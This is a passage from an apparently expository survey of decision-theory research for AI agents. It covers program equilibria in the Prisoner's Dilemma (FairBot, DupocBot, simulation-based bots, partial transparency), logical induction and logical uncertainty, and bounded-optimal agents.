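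Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, called a folk theorem. Program equilibria can give the players any combination of expected payoffs that they could reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when everyone else tries to keep its payoff down, and it equals 1 in the game above.

His proof relies on programs that compare code, and these are fragile. If somebody adds a comment to one copy of CliqueBot, the two copies defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A list of acceptable opponents would help a little, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

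### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail.

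Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot cooperates, so B is true. If B is provable, A is true for the same reason.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, and by step 1 both are true.
3. PA can carry out this argument from the text of the two programs, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
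4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The agent with the two bills also acted on a proof that made itself true, but that proof led it to the worse option. FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, so its self-fulfilling proof leads to the better outcome. The argument also works when the two programs have different text. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different proof systems if both systems include a suitable common core.

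FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious waste. Their PrudentBot avoids it with an extra check, cooperating only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with CooperateBot.

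PrudentBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent to check whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. It needs the extra axiom for opponents like FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything.

FairBot and PrudentBot are idealised in two ways. They determine whether a proof of any length exists, which in general requires a halting oracle like the one in Slepnev's agent, and they have the opponent's complete code.

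### A limit on the length of proofs

Critch replaces the unlimited search with a limited one. The resulting program, DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks through every proof of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

The limit on proof length seems to rule out cooperation between two copies of DupocBot(k), because a proof that traced the copy's search through every text of k characters would be far longer than k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the copies would cooperate, and all either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

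His answer uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

The system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold k̂, provided that f(k) grows faster than the length needed to verify, inside the system, a proof whose length is proportional to the logarithm of k.

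For DupocBot, let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and DupocBot(k) cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The system can verify this for all k at once from the program's text. So two copies cooperate whenever k is above some threshold.

The proof fits within the limit because it is a general argument in which the limit k is a variable, followed by a line that fills in the actual number, so it doesn't need to include each step of the search. Writing a limit of a million takes only about twenty binary digits, so as the limit is raised, it grows much faster than the proof does.

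Critch extends the result to pairs of programs with different code and different proof-search limits. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, search further when the opponent's code is longer, and have a large enough limit.

He also imagines two of these programs running on separate computers and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither output can affect the other, so CDT seems to favour printing "defect" for an extra point. But no program can gain that point against an opponent that cooperates only after proving that the program will cooperate too.

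Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold for k exists, but nobody knows how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses this as an open problem for mathematicians: given a proof of k symbols that P follows from its own provability, how long might the shortest proof of P be? Levine would like an upper bound that is polynomial in k, with explicit constants, for one standard system. As a first step, he suggests running limited searches in a weak system for two particular programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

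Even a modest threshold might be too high in practice, because the number of texts to search grows exponentially with their length. The result shows that a finite search is enough, but it doesn't yet give a program that is practical to run.

### When a search has to fail

A program can have trouble proving that its opponent cooperates even when this is obvious to a person. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give the example of CupodTrollBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is the program CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Its search obviously fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. But to establish that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters will fail.

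When a program's proof search fails, there isn't always a short proof of the action it then takes. Consider a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that it will defect, and otherwise defects. As with the chicken rule, a sound system can't contain such a proof, because finding it would make the program cooperate. The program therefore defects, but the system can't prove this within k characters.

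Whether DupocBot's proof fits is tied to an open question about consistency. For any particular n, PA can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction up to n characters long, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about n characters. If DupocBot's proof fits, the answer is yes and both programs cooperate. If it doesn't fit, DupocBot defects against an opponent that was going to cooperate.

The same question arises for a PrudentBot that uses a single limit for both of its searches. Duclaux and colleagues find that two copies cooperate if the necessary proofs fit within the limit and defect if they don't. Limiting the search therefore hinders PrudentBot more than FairBot, because there is a short proof that a search succeeds when that proof helps bring the success about, but there may be no short proof that a search fails.

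To check such arguments, Duclaux and colleagues wrote out the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small, trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents wrote most of it in about two months, using definitions and statements the researchers designed. A reader has to accept ten basic definitions and an existing library of logic, but doesn't have to trust the agents.

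About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Critch and later authors had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, but this is enough for the limited version of Löb's theorem. Twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. The Lean proofs decide 69 of them, and the other nine depend on the open question about consistency.

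They also settle the pairing of DupocBot against CupodBot, which earlier researchers had left open. CupodBot, DupocBot's mirror image, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image must therefore take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. The same symmetry shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when k is large, just as two copies of DupocBot cooperate.

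### Running the opponent instead

Instead of searching for proofs, a program could run its opponent to see what the opponent does. But if both programs do this, each starts a copy of the other, which starts another copy, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019) avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without running the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

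When two of these programs meet, each run has probability ε of being the last. If d is the expected number of runs in the chain, including the original, then d = 1 + (1 − ε)d, which gives d = 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies that move, and so on back to the original. Both programs therefore cooperate with certainty.

Suppose a player submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p. The simulated run receives the same input as the real one, so the program can't save its cooperation for the simulation. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the other player's expected payoff is

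1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is less than one half, this is highest when p is 1. At ε = 0.1, a player who always defects gets 1.2 and one who always cooperates gets 2. At ε = 0.6, a constant defector would get 2.2. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the defector's payoff to 1.02, but the average chain then has a hundred runs. At exactly zero the chain never ends, so the method needs some imperfection to work.

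The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. But it can handle opponents whose code is hard to reason about. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, even if it is easy to run.

They also show why the method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the simulations may multiply forever.

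Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each give all three players 3 points each or keep 8, while player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If one player defects, it gets 11, but this falls to 5 if the other also defects and player 1 takes points from the first defector. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

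Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It simulates every player in each of those rounds, passing on the sequence with some of its first numbers removed. The count falls with each level of simulation, so the simulations end. The programs can also detect which player defected first.

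With shared random numbers, simulation can support any payoffs the players could reach, including by coordinating their randomness, as long as each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove a comparable result only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Both the three-player game and the Prisoner's Dilemma above have this form. In other games, simulation alone can't support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, and exactly which ones it can support is an open question.

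### Seeing only part of the opponent

All of these programs still need the opponent's full code, if only to run it. Oesterheld and co-authors relaxed this requirement in their 2023 work on similarity-based cooperation. As Duclaux and colleagues describe the setup, each program receives one number that measures how similar the two programs are, and chooses its probability of cooperating from that number alone.

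Suppose two programs cooperate whenever the score is high, and one player considers switching to a program that always defects. If the switch lowers the score enough to make the opponent defect with probability d, then under the payoffs above the player gains 1 from defecting and loses 2d on average from the opponent's response. The switch therefore brings no net gain if d is at least one half. For the pair to be an equilibrium, subtler changes, such as defecting only occasionally, must also lower the score enough to bring no net gain. CliqueBot in effect uses a score that reacts to every change, including harmless ones.

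Duclaux and colleagues fix a finite set of possible programs. The only information each program receives about its opponent is a belief, which assigns a probability to every program in the set, rather than a single number. A transparency map produces this belief from the opponent's actual program. As before, in equilibrium neither player can gain by submitting a different program from the set, taking into account how the switch would change the opponent's belief.

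If the map always assigns probability one to the actual program, this is Tennenholtz's game. If it produces the same belief for every program, the players learn nothing, and submitting a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Between these extremes, information about a program helps only if it reveals something about how the program will act in the game. Suppose players can always replace their programs with ones that look the same to the opponent but take any action they like. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the outcomes of pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, are then the same as in the ordinary game. For example, seeing how a program behaves on a list of test inputs doesn't protect a player if the program can behave differently on other inputs.

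A version of DupocBot adapted to beliefs considers each possible opponent. It adds up the probabilities of those it can prove would cooperate with it if they were certain which program they faced, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a number that measures its caution. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one it considered unlikely.

### How much transparency is enough?

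The experiments use eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Two of the pairings depend on the open question about consistency, and the main results assume that the short proofs don't exist.

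With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which the probability of mutual cooperation is 1, 11/18 or 0. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 random starting mixtures of the eight programs to see which of these a population might reach. Each program's share grew whenever the program earned more than average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955. If the short proofs do exist, 959 populations reach full cooperation and 41 remain at mutual defection.

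Partial transparency is modeled with beliefs that give more probability to programs resembling the actual opponent. One version measures resemblance by counting the opponents that two programs treat differently, and the other by comparing the structure of their code. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so at a level of 0.48 the signal provides 1.44 bits on average.

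The table gives the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution (α) | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these levels is abrupt. With behavioural beliefs and α at 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when behavioural transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they keep cycling and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

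Full transparency passes the friction test for programs that tolerate some doubt, because slightly less transparency leads to the same cooperation. It fails when α is 1 and programs demand certainty. With anything less than full transparency, these beliefs assign some probability to each of the eight programs, and every program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of them. The demand for certainty therefore rules out cooperation, so the decision rule is more of an obstacle than the missing information.

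The thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the researchers constructed the beliefs. In these experiments a player can't write a new program designed to resemble a cooperator, although hidden code would give it a reason to do so. Whether there is a single threshold also depends on the open question about consistency. If the short proofs exist, full cooperation at higher levels of caution appears at some low levels of transparency, disappears, and returns at higher ones.

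### Adjusting numbers instead of choosing programs

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace the program with a number that a player can adjust gradually, as machine-learning systems adjust their internal settings. Player i chooses θᵢ, and its probability of cooperating is

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's number, σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly changes its own number in whatever direction raises its own payoff.

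Suppose both players start near an even chance of cooperating. If one raises its number enough to increase its own probability of cooperating by a small amount δ, the other's probability rises by about γδ. With the payoffs at the start of this section, the first player loses δ from its own change and gains 2γδ from the other's. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation when γ is above one half. In the version of the game that Todorov and colleagues use, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7, and their simulations closely match this value.

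Learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, however. With γ at 0.7, above 3/7, players can learn to reach the highest permitted number, 5, where both almost always cooperate and get about 3. But if one player switches to −5, its probability of cooperating falls to about 18%, while the other's falls only to 82%, and the player that switched gets about 3.94. With γ at 1.5, no such switch raises a player's payoff.

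This model needs no proofs or simulations, but it assumes each player has full access to the other's number. It also fixes how strongly the players respond to each other, whereas someone who submits a program can choose whether it responds at all. Todorov and colleagues partly address this by letting small neural networks learn how strongly to respond. Networks that begin with a strong response learn to cooperate, but those that begin with none don't reliably do so.

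## Can an agent have graded beliefs about its own computations?

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects if the shortest proof is one character too long. A person reading the opponent's code would form an opinion long before she found a proof, and would revise it as she read further. Levine calls this a case of logical uncertainty and suggests that a program could hold a probability that its opponent will cooperate while it is still searching for a proof. An agent could also assign probabilities to its own later conclusions and choices. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow either kind of probability.

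### The 87,653rd digit of π

Suppose we know which program a computer runs but not what it will output. If someone chose the input by tossing a coin that we didn't see, we can look at the coin, and Bayes' rule gives the right update. If we know the input but haven't had time to work out what the program does with it, we have to think rather than observe, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover changes in belief that come from thinking.

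Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give φ a probability of 10%. But if φ is true, it is provable, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability one. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability one. The laws therefore allow φ only a probability of zero or one, and nobody can tell which is right without doing the calculation.

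The usual defence of these laws is that a bookmaker could sell anyone who breaks them a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Eells pointed out that this standard is too demanding for a limited reasoner. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always beat a customer who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient customer is safe.

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the law about implications should apply only once somebody has proved the implication. That permits a probability of 10% for the digit, but also 97%. Getting the probabilities right eventually is not enough either, because a reasoner could do that by giving every sentence probability zero, listing all possible proofs, and switching a sentence to one when its proof turned up. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) raises a similar worry about algorithms whose probabilities merely converge to a consistent set, since the probabilities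 they assign to a computation's result may become reasonable only after they have run it.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) therefore limits the reasoner's running time and tests it on a series of sentences, each stating that the first digit of a particular enormous number is 1. By Benford's law, a statistical regularity, about 30% of these sentences should be true, so a reasoner that can't calculate the digits in time should learn to assign each sentence a probability of 30%.

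### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 10% on day n means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for ten cents that day. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to find sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

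A trader is a program that produces, for each day, a rule for buying and selling in response to the prices so far, including that day's. It is efficient if the time it takes to produce the rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The amounts it trades must change continuously with the prices, so it can't jump from buying heavily just below 50 cents to selling at 50.

Some sentences are never proved or disproved, so we can't value a trader's holdings by their final payouts. Instead, each day we value the trader's cash and shares under every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

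For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost a total of $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment.

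The limit on losses excludes a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss, because the gambler's debts could grow without bound. A bookmaker who has calculated one digit of π no longer discredits an agent's beliefs by betting on it, because he wins at most a dollar and exploitation requires an efficient method of winning repeatedly.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

The prices on a given day depend on what the traders will do, which depends on the prices. Suppose there is only one trader and one sentence. Let x be the price and t(x) the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, with a negative number for a sale. The price then moves from x to x + t(x), stopping at 0 or 1 if it reaches either. Because t is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some price doesn't move. At such a price the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it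 can't make a profit whether the sentence is true or false. For example, if the trader buys 0.6 − x shares, every price moves to 0.6, where the trader does nothing. The same argument works for many sentences at once.

An exact fixed point may be a number that a program can't write down, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one that lets the trader gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Over all days, the gains total less than a dollar.

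To defend against every efficient trader, the algorithm combines them into one. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and discards any output that arrives late. Trader k joins on day k. For each trader and each budget of b whole dollars, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader that it scales down whenever the copy might lose more than b, and gives this copy the weight 2^(−k−b). The copies' losses can't add up to more than

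Σₖ Σ_b b·2^(−k−b) = $2.

No efficient trader can exploit the market. Suppose trader k could. Its losses would be bounded, so some budget would be large enough never to restrict its trades. The copy of trader k with that budget would make unlimited gains, even after multiplying by its small weight, and the other copies could lose at most $2 in total. The combined trader's gains would then also be unlimited, but the algorithm chooses prices that keep those gains below $1.

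### What the prices learn

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at one dollar and contradictions at zero.

Logical inductors can learn a pattern well before the deductive process proves its instances. For example, a program might always return 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and take longer to run as its input n grows. The claim "on input n, the program returns 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each n. The price on day n of the claim about input n tends to a dollar as n grows, even if the deductive process won't finish running the program on that input until long afterwards. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy such claims at a discount and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician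 G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

A similar argument explains the 10% probability for digits of π. Some digits are too far out for anyone to calculate in time. If no efficient method can pick out places among them where a 7 is more or less common than usual, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to ten cents, because a trader would profit on average from any other lasting price. Once deduction settles whether a particular digit is a 7, the price of that claim moves to zero or one dollar.

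Good probabilities can still be far off on average. Suppose one distant digit determines whether a single sentence is true, the next digit determines ten sentences, the next a hundred, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence 50%. But each block is so much larger than all the earlier ones combined that, after most blocks, nearly all the sentences so far have the same truth value. For sequences like this, Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee only that the average error keeps returning to zero. It stays there if the frequency of true sentences settles down, or if the reasoner learns each answer before making the next prediction.

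### Knowing its own prices

A program computes the prices, so a sentence of arithmetic can describe them. For example, the sentence "The price of φ on day 50 is above 0.7" is true or false, and the program assigns it a price too.

Suppose a program can efficiently write down a series of sentences φₙ, and consider the claim that the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7. If the price is in that range and at least δₙ from both ends, the claim's price on the same day is above 1 − εₙ. If the price is outside the range by at least δₙ, the claim's price is below εₙ. Both δₙ and εₙ shrink to zero. A logical inductor thus comes to know its own beliefs to any precision, but the guarantee never covers a price right at the edge of the range.

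That gap protects it from paradox. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is 30 cents, χₙ is true and a buyer gains 70 cents. If the price is 70 cents, χₙ is false and a seller keeps the 70 cents. χₙ is also false at exactly 50 cents, so every possible price is wrong by at least 50 cents.

The price nevertheless tends to 0.5. If it kept falling below 0.49, a trader could repeatedly buy a share and collect a dollar once somebody confirmed what the price had been. If it kept rising above 0.51, a trader could profit by selling. Once the price is close to 0.5, a buyer pays about 50 cents and receives a dollar on the days when the price is just under one half. If a fraction f of the sentences are true, buying every day earns an average of about f − 0.5 dollars per share. A lasting f of 0.6 would earn buyers ten cents a share, and a lasting f of 0.4 would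 earn sellers the same. So f has to keep returning to one half, and no efficient trader can make an unlimited profit by picking out the true sentences.

A trader that reacted to the exact price could always bet correctly, because the exact price determines whether χₙ is true. The continuity rule prevents this. A trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must trade nothing at some price in between, and at that price it has no effect on the market. If the threshold is p instead of 0.5, the price tends to p, and the sentences look true a fraction p of the time to any efficient test. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that blurring self-knowledge in this way is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid such paradoxes.

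### Trusting its later self

An agent that relies on reasoning it hasn't done yet needs some confidence in its future beliefs. At a minimum, its probability for a statement today should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Logical inductors satisfy this condition in the long run, but the condition isn't enough to justify trusting those later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives a statement φ a probability of 50% and is certain that its later self will work out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. The later probability it expects is 50% on average, the same as today's, but it would be irrational to adopt its later self's beliefs.

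Real trust would look more like this:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes". If the agent learned that it was going to be more than 95% sure of φ, it would become about 95% sure of φ now. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can't have the corresponding trust in its own proofs.

The formula needs one correction. Let φ be "my later price for φ is below 0.5". If the agent learns that the later price is 0.5 or more, it should give φ a probability of zero, because φ is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by using a condition whose weight rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price rises through a narrow band above p. A logical inductor gives φ a very low probability if it learns that its later price will be exactly 0.5, but about one half if it learns only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5.

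If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over PA also learns to assign probability approaching one to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" as n grows. The probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between zero and one, because PA can neither prove nor disprove that sentence.

This avoids the Löbian obstacle for beliefs by replacing proof with growing confidence. But the theorem covers only later stages of the same algorithm, and an agent that builds a successor may want to change the algorithm. The theorem also gives little assurance that the successor will act well, which depends on more than the accuracy of its probabilities.

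### How long is the long run?

A logical inductor's guarantees concern what happens eventually, for whole series of sentences, and don't cover any particular sentence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so the prices for the first billion days could be nonsense. In their example, the price of "φ and ψ" on day 17 might be 0.12 while the price of ψ is 0.01, which makes the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 per cent unless the definition caps it at one.

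This weakens Levine's suggestion about opponents. Two programs may meet only once, and no theorem guarantees a good probability estimate for that one meeting. The guarantees would be more useful to a program that faced a long series of opponents and could check its earlier predictions.

The algorithm is also very slow. On day n it runs the first n traders and searches possible prices by brute force, so it needs much more computation than the traders it resists. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and say that no program can compute how long it takes to converge. They present the algorithm as a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is also useless in practice but shares its basic idea with many practical methods of combining experts' predictions.

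Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the paper, later criticised the theory. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020), he and David Krueger object that it gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of the computation needed. The theorems show only that a logical inductor will eventually learn every pattern of certain kinds. The theory therefore can't establish that an agent is unable to predict another agent's choice in a given amount of time, which would require an upper bound, or that an agent can foresee its own choice by tomorrow, which would require an estimate of the time needed.

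Some of the inconsistency on any given day is unavoidable. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of a theory of inductive reasoning: its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. In a framework from 1982, every truth of arithmetic has probability one. No formula of arithmetic can define those probabilities, because "has probability one" would then define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues then base the probabilities on what the axioms prove instead of on what is true. Formulas can define some of the resulting probabilities, but no program can compute them.

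In logical induction, a program can compute each day's prices, but these aren't fully consistent. They become consistent only in the limit, which no program can compute. Many people also wanted a reasoner who had seen every instance of a general claim to become certain of it, but logical induction doesn't guarantee this. For example, the price of "PA is consistent" does not converge to certainty.

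### Beliefs about acts not taken

A logical inductor doesn't choose anything, not even what to think about next. The obvious way to turn it into an agent is to have it take the act with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that act. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant explains why this doesn't work well.

One obstacle is that nobody observes the results of untaken actions. Suppose an agent of this kind faces the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills every day and takes the five. On some day the price of "the agent takes the ten" is 0.1 cents, and the price of "the agent takes the ten and doesn't get ten dollars" is 0.09 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 90% chance that the agent wouldn't get ten dollars if it took the ten. If it would get nothing in that case, taking the ten has an expected value of $1, so the agent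 takes the five again.

The sentence priced at 0.09 cents is false, so a trader can profit by selling it, but the trader makes at most 0.09 cents a share. If the two prices shrink quickly enough from day to day, the trader's total profit stays finite and the logical induction criterion isn't violated. The criterion forces both prices to zero, but the agent's choice depends on their ratio, which can stay at 90%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a sentence ψ is a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. However, if the agent is a program that won't take the ten, adding "the agent takes the ten" makes the theory inconsistent, so every sentence follows from it.

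Random exploration would help. If the agent unpredictably took the ten on 1% of days, the price of "the agent takes the ten" would stay near one cent while the price of the false sentence went to zero, so the ratio would also go to zero. But the agent would then learn only what happens when it acts at random, which is the security guard's problem. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether logical inductors have good beliefs about impossible suppositions, such as that a deterministic program does something it doesn't do. A later proposal, bounded rational inductive agents, tests an agent's choices directly instead of deriving them from its prices.

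The other obstacle is that no one knows how to make an agent updateless about computations. Suppose a reliable predictor calculates a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, she asks the agent for $100. If it is even, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if it would have paid had the digit been odd. Before anyone has calculated the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. An agent that has already worked out that the digit is odd refuses to pay, because paying would only lose it $100.

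Under updateless decision theory, the agent would follow the policy that looked best beforehand. When information comes from outside, the agent can keep its original probabilities and treat each observation as an input to the policy. A logical inductor can't separate its probabilities from what it learns in this way, because the thinking that reveals the digit is part of the same process that turns its early nonsense into reasonable beliefs. If the agent goes back to its prices from day 10, it forgets the digit along with nearly everything else it has learned. It could choose on day 10 a rule for using its later conclusions, but it would have to judge that rule by its day-10 prices.

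## Can rational choice be defined without assuming that the agent can work everything out?

A logical inductor gives a limited reasoner sensible beliefs in the long run, but it doesn't choose actions. Under the usual theory of choice, an agent should take the act with the highest expected value, but finding that act may take longer than the agent has.

### Judging the program instead of the move

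*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) criticised the standard that most AI research had used, which only requires a program to return the best act eventually. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long. I. J. Good and Herbert Simon had suggested taking into account the time and computation that thinking takes, so that an agent would choose the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But working out the best way to think about a move can be harder than working out the move.

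Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to the program instead. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the average score of program l on that machine across a range of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L.

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. Some program therefore always meets the standard, even though none can play perfect chess within the time limit.

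In a small example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an act. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The machine must act at a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, using the best answer it has by then. If it runs only the slowest procedure, it finishes in time 30% of the time and averages 0.21. If it runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it averages 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other program does better, so a bounded-optimal machine never runs the 7-second procedure, even though that procedure gives the best answer. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At the best letter rate, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware.

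This approach also avoids the problem with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. Someone comparing programs from outside can see that one earns five dollars and another earns ten, without having to ask what a program would have earned by doing something it doesn't do.

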